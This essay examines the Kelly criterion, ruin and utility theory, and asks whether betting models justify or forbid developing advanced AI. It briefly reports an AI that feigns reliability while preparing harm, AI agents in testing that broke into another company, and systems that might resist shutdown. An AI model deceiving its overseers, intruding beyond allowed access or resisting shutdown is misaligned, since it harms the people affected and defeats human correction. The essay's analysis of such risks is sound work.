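# Kelly betting, ruin and ergodicity as models for civilizational risk-taking

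## The argument that civilization should not bet everything

The Kelly criterion is a rule gamblers and investors can use to decide how much of their money to put on each of a series of favourable bets. John L. Kelly Jr., a researcher at Bell Labs, introduced it in a 1956 paper. One of its lessons is that a gambler can go broke on good bets by making them too large. More recently, several writers have applied the rule to decisions that put civilization at stake, especially the decision to develop advanced AI. Scott Alexander gave a short, direct version of the argument in "Kelly Bets on Civilization", a March 2023 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

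### Aaronson's nuclear comparison

Alexander was answering Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working at OpenAI. People had been writing to Aaronson that OpenAI and its rivals were risking humanity's future. In *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post, he explained why he did not want language models shut down, partly by pointing to the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 80s. They felt certain that they were saving the world. But the regulation they brought about raised the industry's costs and forced a greater reliance on fossil fuels, which, by Aaronson's account, helped create the climate crisis. The worry is that people who feel just as certain about AI could do comparable harm by blocking it.

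Aaronson allows that the story might have another twist. If warming turned out to be the only thing preventing an ice age, the activists would have saved civilization after all. He takes the story as a lesson about confidence, so he declines to endorse anyone's detailed scenario for AI, utopian or catastrophic. He says his "Faust parameter", the highest probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, "might be as high as 0.02".

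Not everyone accepts the history. The writer Jim Prosser, in a passage that Gruber (2026) quotes approvingly, argues that the disasters killed nuclear power, because utilities cancelled more than a hundred planned American reactors after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten blamed the deregulation of electricity markets. Alexander sides with Aaronson here, which does little harm to his argument, because he uses nuclear power as his example of a bet that the world should have taken.

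Alexander's first answer to Aaronson is that technology's good overall track record does not justify every project. If Osama bin Laden were starting a virus lab, nobody would have to let him continue just because past fears of science were exaggerated. Alexander says other technologies fail in limited, predictable ways, whereas a faulty AI might pretend to work well while it prepared to do as much damage as possible. But he concedes that opponents of every technology probably have a story about why theirs is the exception, so he offers another argument, "closer to my true objection", about the size of the bet.

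### The coin

A gambler has $1,000 and can bet as much as she likes on one coin flip a day. The bet is at even odds, so she either gains or loses the amount she stakes. She calls the coin correctly 75% of the time. How much should she bet?

One way to compare her options is by expected value, the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If she stakes the whole $1,000 once, she has a 75% chance of $2,000 and a 25% chance of nothing, so the expected value is 0.75 × $2,000 + 0.25 × $0 = $1,500. Every dollar she stakes becomes $1.50 on average. By this measure she should stake everything every day, which gives an expected value of $1,000 × 1.5⁵, or about $7,594, after five days.

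That average comes entirely from the roughly 24% chance (0.75⁵) that she wins all five flips and ends with $32,000. In the other 76% of cases she has nothing. Growth is multiplicative, meaning each flip multiplies whatever the previous flips left her, so a single loss multiplies her money by zero and cancels every earlier win. The table compares her with two more cautious bettors on the same coin.

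| Stake on each flip | Mean after five flips | Most likely result | Chance of having nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,002.50 | $1,003 | 0 |
| Half of current wealth | $3,052 | $2,531 | 0 |
| Everything | $7,594 | $0 | 76% |

(Alexander gives $1,008 for the $1 bettor. The average gain is 50 cents a flip, so five flips add only $2.50.)

The contrast grows extreme with more flips. After fifty days of staking everything, her expected wealth is roughly $640 billion. All of it comes from the 1 in 1.8 million chance that she has won every time and holds about a quintillion dollars, which is more money than exists. The probability that she is broke is 99.999943%. A reader on Astral Codex Ten calculated that figure to replace Alexander's, which had more nines.

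Going broke in this game is an example of ruin, a loss after which the bettor cannot play again, however good the coin. If she stakes everything each day and never stops, ruin is certain, as *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) notes for games of this kind. If she instead stakes a fixed fraction of her current wealth, she can never reach exactly zero (if money divides without limit), but she can come close. If she stakes half her wealth each time on this same 75% coin, three losses at the start leave her with one-eighth of her money, and she then needs six straight wins to get back above $1,000. *Hedging in Sequential Experiments* (2024), which uses this example, comments that someone with a limited budget may consider this ruin too.

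The Kelly criterion recommends betting half of the bankroll on this coin, using a formula derived in the next section. Alexander does not put much weight on the exact figure. He concludes that even someone who knows of a really good bet should not put everything on it at once.

### From the coin to civilization

Alexander argues that science and technology are, on average, very good bets. Some have gone badly (he lists leaded gasoline, thalidomide and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer), but society mostly recovered and the gains were far larger. So whenever civilization can stake much less than everything on a new technology, it should. Going full speed ahead on nuclear power might have meant one or two more Chernobyls, but he thinks it would have been well worth it. Nobody should stake everything on a bet, however, even a great one, and he writes, "Pursuing a technology that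 could destroy the world is betting 100%." AI might be such a technology, so its good average prospects are not enough to justify the bet. The record of earlier technologies is a poor guide because those were bets that civilization could survive losing.

He illustrates the difference by imagining ten technologies that each have even odds of going well. Ten like nuclear power would probably leave the world prosperous after a few accidents, while ten like AI would almost certainly leave nobody alive. Several readers objected that stipulating even odds assumes the very thing in dispute. Aaronson would presumably agree, since he wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023) that he was still not fully on board with the scenario, associated with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an unaligned AI sooner or later destroys everyone.

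Alexander does not treat the rule as absolute. "It's not that you should never do this," he writes, since every technology has some tiny chance of destroying the world. He supposes that the first vaccination had a 0.000000001% chance of producing a pathogen that killed everybody. A rule against ever staking everything would then have forbidden the vaccine. He also agrees with Aaronson that a world that never tries to build AI, and dies of something else a century or two later, is a depressing prospect.

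### What the money is worth

Whether a gambler who stakes everything is making a mistake depends on how much the outcomes are worth, as well as on the coin. Readers on Astral Codex Ten quoted an instruction, which is not in the current version of the essay, to assume that each extra dollar is worth as much to the gambler as the last. One of them replied that, on this assumption, she should bet everything each turn, because the tiny chance of an enormous fortune is worth the near-certainty of losing $1,000.

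A utility function, a rule that assigns a numerical value to each outcome, does this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. Under this theory, a person should weight each outcome's utility by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. If utility is linear in money, so that $1,000 has a utility of 1,000 and $2,000 a utility of 2,000, maximizing expected utility is the same as maximizing expected value. Betting everything on one flip then has an expected utility of 0.75 × 2,000 = 1,500, against 1,000 for staying out, so she should flip.

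Doubts about expected value are much older than Kelly. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and collects $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected value (a half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the total is infinite. Someone who maximizes expected value would therefore have to sell everything they own to play once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* treats this as at least an apparent counterexample to the principle of maximizing expected value. HET Website's *Bernoulli and the St. Petersburg Paradox* explains Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century solution, which was that extra wealth adds less utility the more a person already has, a relationship he expressed with a logarithm.

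Log utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. If going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds one unit, so does going from $2,000 to $4,000, while falling from $1,000 to $500 subtracts one. If a person with log utility has $1,000 and is offered a fair coin flip that either doubles or halves it, her expected wealth after the flip is $1,250, but her expected change in utility is zero, so she is indifferent to playing. Log utility has no upper or lower limit. Each halving of wealth subtracts another unit, and because no number of halvings reaches zero, the utility of having nothing is minus infinity.

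Bernoulli's logarithm makes the original game worth a finite amount, but the paradox returns for any utility function without an upper limit if the prizes grow fast enough. The encyclopedia article *St. Petersburg paradox* credits this point to the mathematician Karl Menger. This problem is one motive for bounded utility, which can never exceed some finite maximum. Suppose that a person with w dollars has utility w/(w + 1,000). Having nothing is worth 0, $1,000 is worth 0.5, $2,000 is worth about 0.67, $32,000 is worth about 0.97, and no fortune is worth as much as 1. If she has $1,000, she should refuse any gamble with more than a 50% chance of leaving her with nothing, whatever the prize.

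If all three people have $1,000 and are offered one double-or-nothing flip for all of it, the person with linear utility accepts if her chance of winning is above 50%. For the person with this particular bounded utility function, the threshold is 75%, so Alexander's coin leaves her exactly indifferent. The person with log utility refuses unless she is certain to win. They disagree only because they value the outcomes differently.

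### The assumptions behind the argument

Alexander's coin example supports a conclusion about AI only if the stake is everything, the bets repeat, and ruin is as bad as it is in the betting model.

The claim that the stake is everything implies that civilization cannot bet a smaller amount. It may look like the safest of these claims, since an extinct civilization keeps nothing in reserve, but readers disputed this implication at once. Some pointed out that AI research consists of many separate projects, which people can expand or cut back as results come in. One argued that refusing a technology outright is the real 100% bet.

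The need for repetition is easier to overlook. Gambles are repeated if the gambler plays each one with whatever the last one left her, and a gamble is one-shot if she faces it once and no later bet depends on the result. The highest probabilities of ruin in Alexander's example come from repetition. Betting everything on a single flip ends in ruin 25% of the time, on five flips 76% of the time, and on fifty flips practically always. If humanity faces one decision about one technology, only the 25% applies. According to *Hedging in Sequential Experiments*, Kelly remarked that if the game stops at some finite time, the best strategy depends on how the gambler feels about "being broke or possessing a fortune". One of Alexander's readers compared repeated gambles to craps and one-shot gambles to Russian roulette, and thought Kelly betting useful only for the repeated kind.

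The distinction between one-off and continuing risks can change a verdict about AI even in analyses that don't mention Kelly. In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a benevolent planner accepts transformative AI with a one-off extinction risk if the risk is below 0.28%, but never accepts AI that brings a continuing risk which grows with consumption per head. However, repetition does not by itself make staking everything irrational. A person with linear utility would stake everything on each of any fixed number of favourable coin flips, while a person with log utility would not do it once. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, a post on LessWrong, disputes the popular claim that expected value is the right guide for a single bet but not for repeated ones.

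So a lot depends on how bad ruin is. In the casino, a ruined gambler loses $1,000 and the chance to keep using her coin. If civilization is ruined, everyone alive dies and whatever would have come later is lost, and neither loss has a market price. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the standard formula for expected loss, which is the probability of the event multiplied by the average loss if it happens, and adds that putting a figure on existential loss requires explicit choices about values.

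Alexander's vaccine example shows how much those choices matter. His 0.000000001% is one chance in a hundred billion. Roughly a billion people were alive when Edward Jenner began vaccinating in 1796, so if only their lives count, the expected loss was a hundredth of one life, which is trivial beside the deaths from smallpox. If 10¹⁵ possible future people also count, the expected loss is 10,000 lives, which has to be compared more carefully with the number vaccination would save. If utility is the logarithm of a quantity that extinction reduces to zero, the expected loss is infinite and nobody should have tried vaccination.

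Alexander does not hold the last view. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For April 2023* (2023), he wrote that he opposes banning AI forever because he thinks society's current path leads towards other existential risks or dystopia. Ideally, he would have the world go very slowly for ten or twenty years, do a great deal of work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and then "take the plunge". He is therefore willing to stake everything once the odds are good enough. This requires treating extinction as a finite loss, and his essay does not say how large that loss is.

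## The Kelly criterion and its justification

Under the Kelly criterion, Alexander's gambler should stake half her money on each flip of her 75% coin, because that stake makes her money grow fastest over many flips. The mathematics is undisputed, but people disagree about why she should choose the stake that maximizes growth. The answer affects whether the rule applies to a civilization that may play only once.

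### Deriving the formula

Suppose a bet pays b to 1: a winner gains b dollars for every dollar staked, and a loser forfeits the stake. A bettor wins with probability p, and in every round she stakes the same share f of whatever money she then has. This share is her stake fraction. A win multiplies her money by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n rounds with W wins and L losses, in any order, she has

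starting money × (1 + bf)ᵂ × (1 − f)ᴸ

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the logarithm of her money has grown per round by an average of

(W/n) log(1 + bf) + (L/n) log(1 − f)

Over many rounds the share of wins, W/n, settles towards p (this is the law of large numbers), and the share of losses settles towards 1 − p. Her long-run growth rate is therefore

g(f) = p log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

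This is also the expected change in the logarithm of her money in a single round, a coincidence that matters later. The Kelly criterion is the rule of choosing f to make g as large as possible. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), and solving for f gives

f* = p − (1 − p)/b

If f* is zero or negative, the odds are not in her favour and she should not bet. At even odds, b is 1 and the formula simplifies to 2p − 1. For p = 0.75, she should bet half her money each round, and it typically grows by a factor of 1.5^0.75 × 0.5^0.25 ≈ 1.14, or about 14% a round.

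A coin that she calls correctly 60% of the time shows what happens on either side of the best stake, which is now 20%.

| Stake on each flip | Growth of the mean per flip | Long-run growth per flip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 60% | 12% | −8.1% |
| 100% | 20% | −100% |

Mean wealth keeps rising with the stake, but long-run growth peaks at a stake of 20% and is gone by 40%. For small stakes at even odds, the growth rate g(f) is roughly (2p − 1)f − f²/2. The first term reflects the bettor's edge, and the second is a penalty for volatility, since a 10% gain and a 10% loss together leave 99% of the money. This approximation peaks at f = 2p − 1 and returns to zero at twice that stake, so doubling the Kelly stake wipes out roughly all the growth.

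Staking more than f* is overbetting, and above a critical fraction it is worse than not playing. The statistician Leo Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, credits Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with noticing this fraction. With probability one, the bettor's fortune grows without limit if she stakes less than the critical fraction and shrinks towards zero if she stakes more, even though every bet favours her. The critical fraction is about 39% for the 60% coin and 84% for Alexander's.

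At f = 1 the expression for g contains log 0, so any chance of losing, however small, makes the whole expected logarithm minus infinity. A bigger prize doesn't help. As b grows without limit, f* rises towards p and never passes it, so someone with a 75% chance of winning should never stake more than three-quarters of her money, whatever the prize. (Whether extinction belongs at the zero point of such a scale is a separate question.)

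### What Kelly and Breiman proved

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) addresses a problem in communication theory. Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information, and Kelly wanted to show that this rate was meaningful even when nobody was encoding messages. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them at even odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler bets everything and doubles his money each time. If it is sometimes wrong, his best possible growth rate, counted in doublings per game, equals Shannon's transmission rate. A wire that is right 75% of the time carries about 0.19 bits per game, which gives 0.19 doublings per game, the same 14% growth as before.

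Kelly then compared two gamblers who play forever, one staking f* and the other staking a different fixed fraction. With probability one, the first will eventually "get ahead and stay ahead". He noted that the comparison did not cover gamblers who vary the fraction as they play.

Breiman allowed rival strategies to depend on time and on all earlier results, and showed that none grows faster than Kelly's in the long run. The ratio of a rival's fortune to the Kelly bettor's almost surely settles to a finite limit, whose expected value is at most one. If the rival's expected growth falls short of the Kelly bettor's by amounts that add up to infinity, the ratio tends to zero. Breiman also showed that, in the limit of large targets, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach a target fortune than Kelly's. For any target, the Kelly bettor's expected time exceeds a rival's by less than a fixed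 constant. When only n coin tosses are allowed for reaching a goal, the Kelly bettor's chance of success is below the best attainable, but the gap shrinks to zero as n grows.

These theorems require many independent rounds, infinitely divisible money, a bettor who knows the probabilities and payoffs, and somebody who will accept bets of any size (Breiman assumes an infinitely wealthy friend). Kelly himself named two essential requirements, that the bettor can reinvest her profits and that she can vary the amount she bets. He illustrated the first with a gambler whose wife gives him one dollar to bet each week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. This gambler should maximize his expected winnings every week, because his bets add up instead of multiplying, so a loss costs him one dollar and doesn't reduce his earlier gains.

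A bettor can apply the rule without knowing her chance of winning, by using her best current estimate of it. Ferguson's lecture notes, *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, use the example of a bettor who starts with no idea how often she will win, so she treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She stakes nothing on the first round. If she would have won it, her estimate rises to two-thirds and she stakes a third of her money on the next. If she would have lost, she stakes nothing again. How fast her money grows still depends on her true chance of winning, and she can lose a lot of it if she is confident in a wrong estimate.

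### Betting less than the formula

Suppose a bettor believes she wins an even-money bet 60% of the time, when the true figure is 55%. She stakes 20% of her money, twice the correct Kelly stake of 10%, and her long-run growth rate is about zero even though the bet is favourable. Staking too little does much less harm. If the true figure is 60%, staking half the Kelly amount still earns about three-quarters of the maximum growth rate.

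This asymmetry is one reason many gamblers and investors use fractional Kelly, which means staking a fixed share of f*. The odds on any bet imply a probability, 1/(1 + b), at which the bet would be fair. Staking 40% of Kelly is the same as moving one's own estimate 60% of the way towards that implied probability and then staking full Kelly. For example, someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing her way, when even odds imply 50%, would bet as if the chance were 54% and stake 8% of her bankroll.

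The other reason is that full Kelly betting is volatile. SimonM, in *Never Go Full Kelly*, observes that 20% of one's net worth seems a lot to bet on something that happens only 60% of the time. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong*, another LessWrong post, reports that after 100 flips of the 60% coin, the full Kelly bettor has a 9.3% chance of having lost at least half her money, compared with 0.58% at 0.4 Kelly. The post suggests that something between 0.2 and 0.5 Kelly suits most people.

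Caution of this second kind is a matter of taste, and economists measure it by relative risk aversion (γ), which is how fast extra consumption loses value. A person with γ = 0 has linear utility, one with γ = 1 has log utility, and above 1 utility has an upper limit. On the 60% coin, a person with γ = 2 stakes 10%, almost exactly half the Kelly stake. On Alexander's coin, she stakes 27%. She isn't making a mistake about growth rates, so theorems about growth shouldn't change her mind.

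### Does the rule need a utility function?

Kelly thought that his rule did not depend on the gambler's tastes. The gambler maximizes the expected logarithm of his money for a reason that, Kelly wrote, "has nothing to do with the value function". Logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. Kelly had considered attaching a cost or value to each outcome, but set that approach aside as too general to shed light on his problem.

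Edward Thorp, the mathematician who invented card counting in blackjack, learned of Kelly's paper from Shannon in 1960 and used the rule at the tables, as Thorp (2006) recalls. His defence of the rule differs slightly from Kelly's. In *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, Thorp (1975) describes it as maximizing log utility and credits Kelly and Breiman with results that distinguish the logarithm from every other utility function, whereas Bernoulli had only proposed it. Ole Peters, in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, goes further by deriving the logarithm from growth over time without a utility function.

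The economist Paul Samuelson spent years attacking this line of thought. He agreed in 1971 that, over a long enough sequence of bets, the Kelly bettor will almost certainly finish richer than someone with a substantially different strategy. But he denied that this made the strategy best, or even approximately best, for people whose utility is not logarithmic. His counterexamples were people with a constant γ other than 1, whose best stake is the same whether they face one bet or a million and so never moves towards f*. On Alexander's coin, someone with γ = 0.5 should stake 80% every time.

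Fight Finance, a set of teaching notes, reproduces one of Samuelson's examples from 1971. An investment turns each dollar into either $2.70 or $0.30, with equal probability. Someone who invests all her wealth in it every round multiplies her mean wealth by 1.5 and her typical wealth by 0.9 each time. Her chance of ending up with more than someone who held cash falls from 50% after one round to 18% after 100 and roughly 0.1% after 1,000. If her utility is linear in wealth, she should still invest everything each round, because the payoffs in the good outcomes grow faster than their probability falls.

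In 1979 Samuelson wrote another essay on the subject, almost entirely in words of one syllable. He again granted that a log-maximizer would beat him with a probability approaching certainty, and again saw no reason to adopt the strategy. Decades after the first exchange, *The Backward Art of Investing Money* gives the plainest statement of his position, that only investors with log utility should maximize long-run growth. In *Risk and Uncertainty* he had already criticized the idea that repeating a bet many times makes it acceptable to someone who would refuse it once.

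He did allow one partial exception, which matters here because bounded utility is a natural choice when the stakes are enormous. If a person's utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth, f* may be the best fixed fraction for her to stake over a long sequence of bets. But she will do better still by changing the fraction as her wealth changes. She also has little reason to hit f* exactly, because many nearby fractions bring her to the same level of utility as the sequence lengthens. Any of them will very probably make her rich enough to be near her upper limit.

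The same argument recurred on LessWrong decades later. In *Never Go Full Kelly*, the pseudonymous SimonM wrote that Kelly betting was about repeated bets, not log utility. His simplest example was a stock that rises or falls 1% with equal probability. Its expected value never changes, but one rise and one fall leave the holder with 0.9999 of her money, so over time she tends to lose. People need a way to allow for this, and Kelly provides one. SimonM added that he didn't really know his own utility function, but knew he wanted to act in ways he could repeat without risking ruin.

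Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, replied that repetition doesn't change how someone with linear utility should bet. If two independent bets multiply her money x by random amounts S₁ and S₂, her expected wealth is E[S₁S₂x] = E[S₁] × E[S₂] × x. She maximizes this by maximizing each factor separately, which means betting everything both times. Demski argued that if this seems crazy, it is because hardly anyone values money linearly, and that it should seem just as crazy for a single bet.

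Staking everything on every bet can be reasonable. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* describes a town of 1,024 people, all with a fatal parasite. One gold coin buys a cure for one randomly chosen resident, and the town has one coin. A pharmacist offers double-or-nothing bets with a 51% chance of winning. Buying one cure gives each resident a 1 in 1,024 chance of being cured, while ten straight wins, which have a 1 in 840 chance, would save everybody. If the pharmacist will play only ten rounds, no strategy beats staking everything each time, and every resident should want the player to do so. The bankroll's growth rate is then minus infinity, but this has no bearing on what the residents care about. If the number of rounds is unlimited, smaller stakes are better. A commenter calculates that staking one coin at a time gives about a 4% chance of saving everybody.

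Demski also explained why the law of large numbers misleads people here. Suppose someone with $100 bets 100 times on a fair coin that triples the stake on heads and loses it on tails. The Kelly formula gives a stake of a quarter of her money each time. If she stakes half instead, each win doubles her money and each loss halves it. She ends with $100 after 50 heads, $400 after 51 and $25 after 49. The bet looks pointless if she considers only the 50-head result, but the other two are nearly as likely and average $212.50. The proportion of heads converges on a half as the number of bets grows, but the number of heads does not converge on half the number of bets, and each head in place of a tail multiplies her final wealth by four.

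Future bets can change what money is worth now. If a person needs $5 for a bus and nothing else matters to her, $2.50 is useless until somebody offers her an even double-or-nothing bet, which makes it worth half a bus ride. Demski thought for a while that this effect could rescue a form of the repetition argument, because a long enough future of bets might push almost anyone's valuation of money towards the logarithm, whatever they ultimately wanted the money for. A result by the economist Jan Mossin, which SimonM had cited, rules this out as a general law. For a family of utility functions, including all those with constant γ, future bets of this kind don't change a person's attitude to the present one.

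The two ended up fairly close together. SimonM said that he had little to add for anyone who already knew their utility function, and had been writing for people who didn't. Demski still thought Kelly a decent rule of thumb, because people's utility does seem roughly logarithmic in money, but he objected that people mistake it for a theorem about how to choose. On the evidence above he is right, as Samuelson was before him. The theorems establish what will happen to a Kelly bettor's money, but we also need a premise about what she wants before we can conclude what she should do.

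### The long run on 100 flips

One such premise is that she wants to finish ahead of other bettors. Kelly's theorem says that she eventually will, almost surely, but how soon depends on the rival. Ferguson's notes have a game that lasts 20 days with a two-thirds chance of winning each day. A rival who stakes everything daily ends with nothing 99.97% of the time, so the Kelly bettor beats her almost every time. (The rival's mean is 315 times her starting money, against about 8 times for the Kelly bettor.)

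A Kelly bettor takes much longer to pull ahead of more sensible rivals. On the 60% coin, a full Kelly bettor is ahead of a 0.4 Kelly bettor with a probability of 63% after ten flips, 70% after 100, and 97% after 1,000. If each bet were a business venture that took a year to resolve, she would have to wait 1,000 years for the 97% probability. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance with the Geometric Mean Strategy* (1993) similarly concludes that the strategy needs a moderate number of plays to get ahead when the risk is low, but can need a very large number for risky ventures and undiversified speculation. She is never certain to be ahead, because after any finite number of flips there is some chance that she has lost every one.

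In a single round on Alexander's coin, anyone who stakes more than half their money finishes ahead of the Kelly bettor 75% of the time. Ferguson describes a theorem by Robert Bell and Thomas Cover that seems to contradict this, but it depends on a preliminary lottery in which each player may swap a dollar for a random sum that averages a dollar. A player who draws a sum spread evenly between $0 and $2, and then bets Kelly, loses at most half the time against any opponent. The guarantee also requires both players to bet on the same coin. If they use separate coins, each with a 75% chance of winning, an opponent who keeps her dollar and stakes all of it finishes ahead 9 times in 16.

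Another defence of the rule is that it gives the best result at every quantile, including the median, the unlucky 5% mark and the lucky 95% mark. If this were exactly true, it would settle the dispute over utility, because everyone who prefers more money to less would choose the same strategy. The table gives the results for three bettors who each start with $1,000 and flip the 60% coin 100 times.

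| Stake on each flip | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (0.4 Kelly) | $1,000 | $3,605 | $13,000 | $4,900 |
| 20% (full Kelly) | $292 | $7,490 | $192,000 | $50,500 |
| 40% (double Kelly) | $0.89 | $783 | $688,000 | $2.2 million |

Full Kelly gives the best median result, but over 100 flips other stakes do better at the 5th and 95th percentiles. At the 5th percentile a bettor has won 52 flips, and the best fixed stake for a 52% win rate is 4%. At the 95th she has won 68, and the best stake is 36%. Over 10,000 flips the win rates at those percentiles are about 59% and 61%, and the best stakes are 18% and 22%. Both stakes approach Kelly's 20% as the number of flips grows, so the claim that full Kelly is best at every percentile is true in the limit but a poor guide to 100 rounds. The stake that maximizes the mean never approaches 20%, because the mean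 depends on a run of luck so rare that it eventually lies beyond any fixed percentile.

Gwern Branwen, who has worked out the exact best play in a 300-flip game with capped total winnings, makes the same point in the comments on *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*. He writes that even 300 rounds is too few for convergence, and that a player who sticks to Kelly gives up a substantial amount of money.

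### An argument for a single round

Most defences of Kelly depend on a long series of future bets, but Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, has one that works for a single bet. Suppose he has $100 and thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. He imagines two selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails, and divides his money between them in proportion to their probability. The heads self bets its $60 on heads, and the tails self bets its $40 on tails. At even odds, $40 on each side cancels out, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads, which is the Kelly stake. If the coin lands heads, he has $120. For another bet on the same coin, the selves get $72 and $48, and the net bet is $24.

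This works at any odds, provided the bettor can take either side. Kelly's paper divides the money the same way. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should spread his whole bankroll over the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, whatever the posted odds. Garrabrant adds the idea that this division is fair. Someone who maximizes expected money gives all $100 to the heads self because it is more likely to be the real one, and nothing to the tails self, which has a 40% chance. Garrabrant connects the fair division with Nash bargaining, in which parties reach agreement by maximizing the product of their utilities. The Kelly bettor maximizes a similar product, with each potential self's wealth weighted by its probability.

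Kelly betting also suits someone who is unsure which theory of a coin is right. Suppose two bettors each have $100 and bet Kelly at even odds, one believing heads has a 60% chance and the other 10%. A third person starts with $200, gives the two theories equal credence, and bets Kelly on her averaged probability. If the coin lands heads, the first two hold $120 and $20, and the third holds $140. By Bayes' theorem, she should now favour the first theory by six to one, which is also the ratio of $120 to $20. She can therefore treat her bankroll as divided between the theories in proportion to her credence in each, with money moving from the theory that predicts worse to the one that predicts better.

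This picture is attractive, and it gives even someone who values every dollar equally a reason to bet Kelly. But maximizing that weighted product is mathematically the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. The argument therefore still relies on log utility, now justified by what potential selves owe each other rather than by what money is worth. Only one of those selves will ever exist, and if the pharmacist allows just ten rounds, the sick residents of the parasite town would be unwise to let the player hold back coins out of fairness to his unlucky self. Garrabrant's bettor must also be able to divide her stake, since someone who must bet all $100 or none of it cannot give the tails self its $40.

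## Whether civilization can choose the size of its stake

The Kelly formula gives the size of a bet, and Kelly listed the freedom to vary that size among his rule's essential requirements. If Alexander is right that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means betting 100%, civilization doesn't have that freedom, and the formula is of little use.

The Kelly rule still works when the size of a bet is fixed, as long as the stake is less than everything the gambler has. Suppose the casino lets Alexander's gambler choose each day between sitting out and staking a set share of her money. If the share is 60%, she should play, because her money typically grows by 13% a round, nearly as fast as at the ideal stake of half. If it is 90%, she should sit out, because her money would typically shrink by 9% a round. But if she must stake everything or nothing, the rule is to sit out whatever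 the odds. It therefore rules out Alexander's vaccine as well as his coin, and can't be used to separate sensible gambles from reckless ones.

### Replies to the 100% claim

Several readers on Astral Codex Ten answered that people can pursue a technology gradually. One pointed out that nuclear research included many civilian and military projects, while other people checked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Another thought that the Kelly criterion supported the opposite of Alexander's conclusion. In their view, Stockfish (a chess program), ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion were separate bets, and the results of each could guide the size of the next.

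These replies confuse the size of the stake with the odds of losing it, which the betting model treats separately. A gambler's stake is what she loses if the coin goes against her. Civilization's stake is the share of what it has that would be gone after the worst outcome, and this has no fixed relation to the effort that goes into a project. Halving the budget of a lab that works on a lethal pathogen doesn't halve the number of people the pathogen could kill. The cut may make an accident less likely, and so may research on whether the atmosphere will ignite, but these improve the odds without changing the stake.

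So a thousand AI projects are a thousand small bets only if the damage each can do is limited. The step-by-step approach also requires that developers learn something about large bets from small ones, which they won't if a faulty AI hides its faults, as Alexander fears. A developer who raised the stake after each success would then have the most at stake when the first failure came.

Giving up AI research altogether could be justified without complete certainty about the critics' predictions, contrary to the reader who called refusal the real 100% bet. Someone can decline a coin flip without being certain that she will lose, because she prefers what she has to the gamble. People can also usually reverse a refusal later, which they can't do with extinction. The reader is right, though, that refusing is less safe than keeping one's money in one's pocket, because civilization faces other dangers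 while it waits. Refusal can also be partial. Another reader noted that people could go on using many kinds of AI without trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches people across most intellectual work.

### Keeping something back

A civilization stakes less than everything only if something would survive the worst outcome. Staged deployment, reversibility and refuges are ways of trying to ensure this, and each limits a different kind of harm.

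Under staged deployment, a developer gives a new system to a few users, watches what happens, and widens access if nothing goes wrong. If harm rises with the number of users, this is a true partial stake. A medical chatbot with a dangerous fault will injure roughly a hundredth as many patients if only one in a hundred can use it. Staging also limits misuse, because the developer can decide who gets the most dangerous functions. It does much less to limit harm that one user can spread to everyone, such as an engineered virus, and nothing to prevent harm that occurs before release.

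Events in 2026 showed the last of these gaps. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) and Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, OpenAI limited access to the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September. But they also report that in July, some 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing internally had already broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and the losses were recoverable.

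In betting terms, the stake is at risk from the moment a developer first runs a system, so limits on release don't bound the exposure before release. Developers can't avoid this exposure entirely, because they have to run a system to find out what it can do. They can reduce it by isolating the system during tests, although OpenAI had tried to do that in July. Civilization could easily absorb the loss from the July test, which also produced useful information, but the test doesn't show that the next loss will be as small.

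Reversibility limits how long a harm lasts. A reversible decision is like a bet that the gambler can call off while the coin is in the air and recover most of her stake. Broad and Metz observe in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process* that companies can currently switch off a system that goes wrong, but some experts worry that future systems will resist. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told them that "we are very far away" from such dangers and that an escaped virus worries him much more. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

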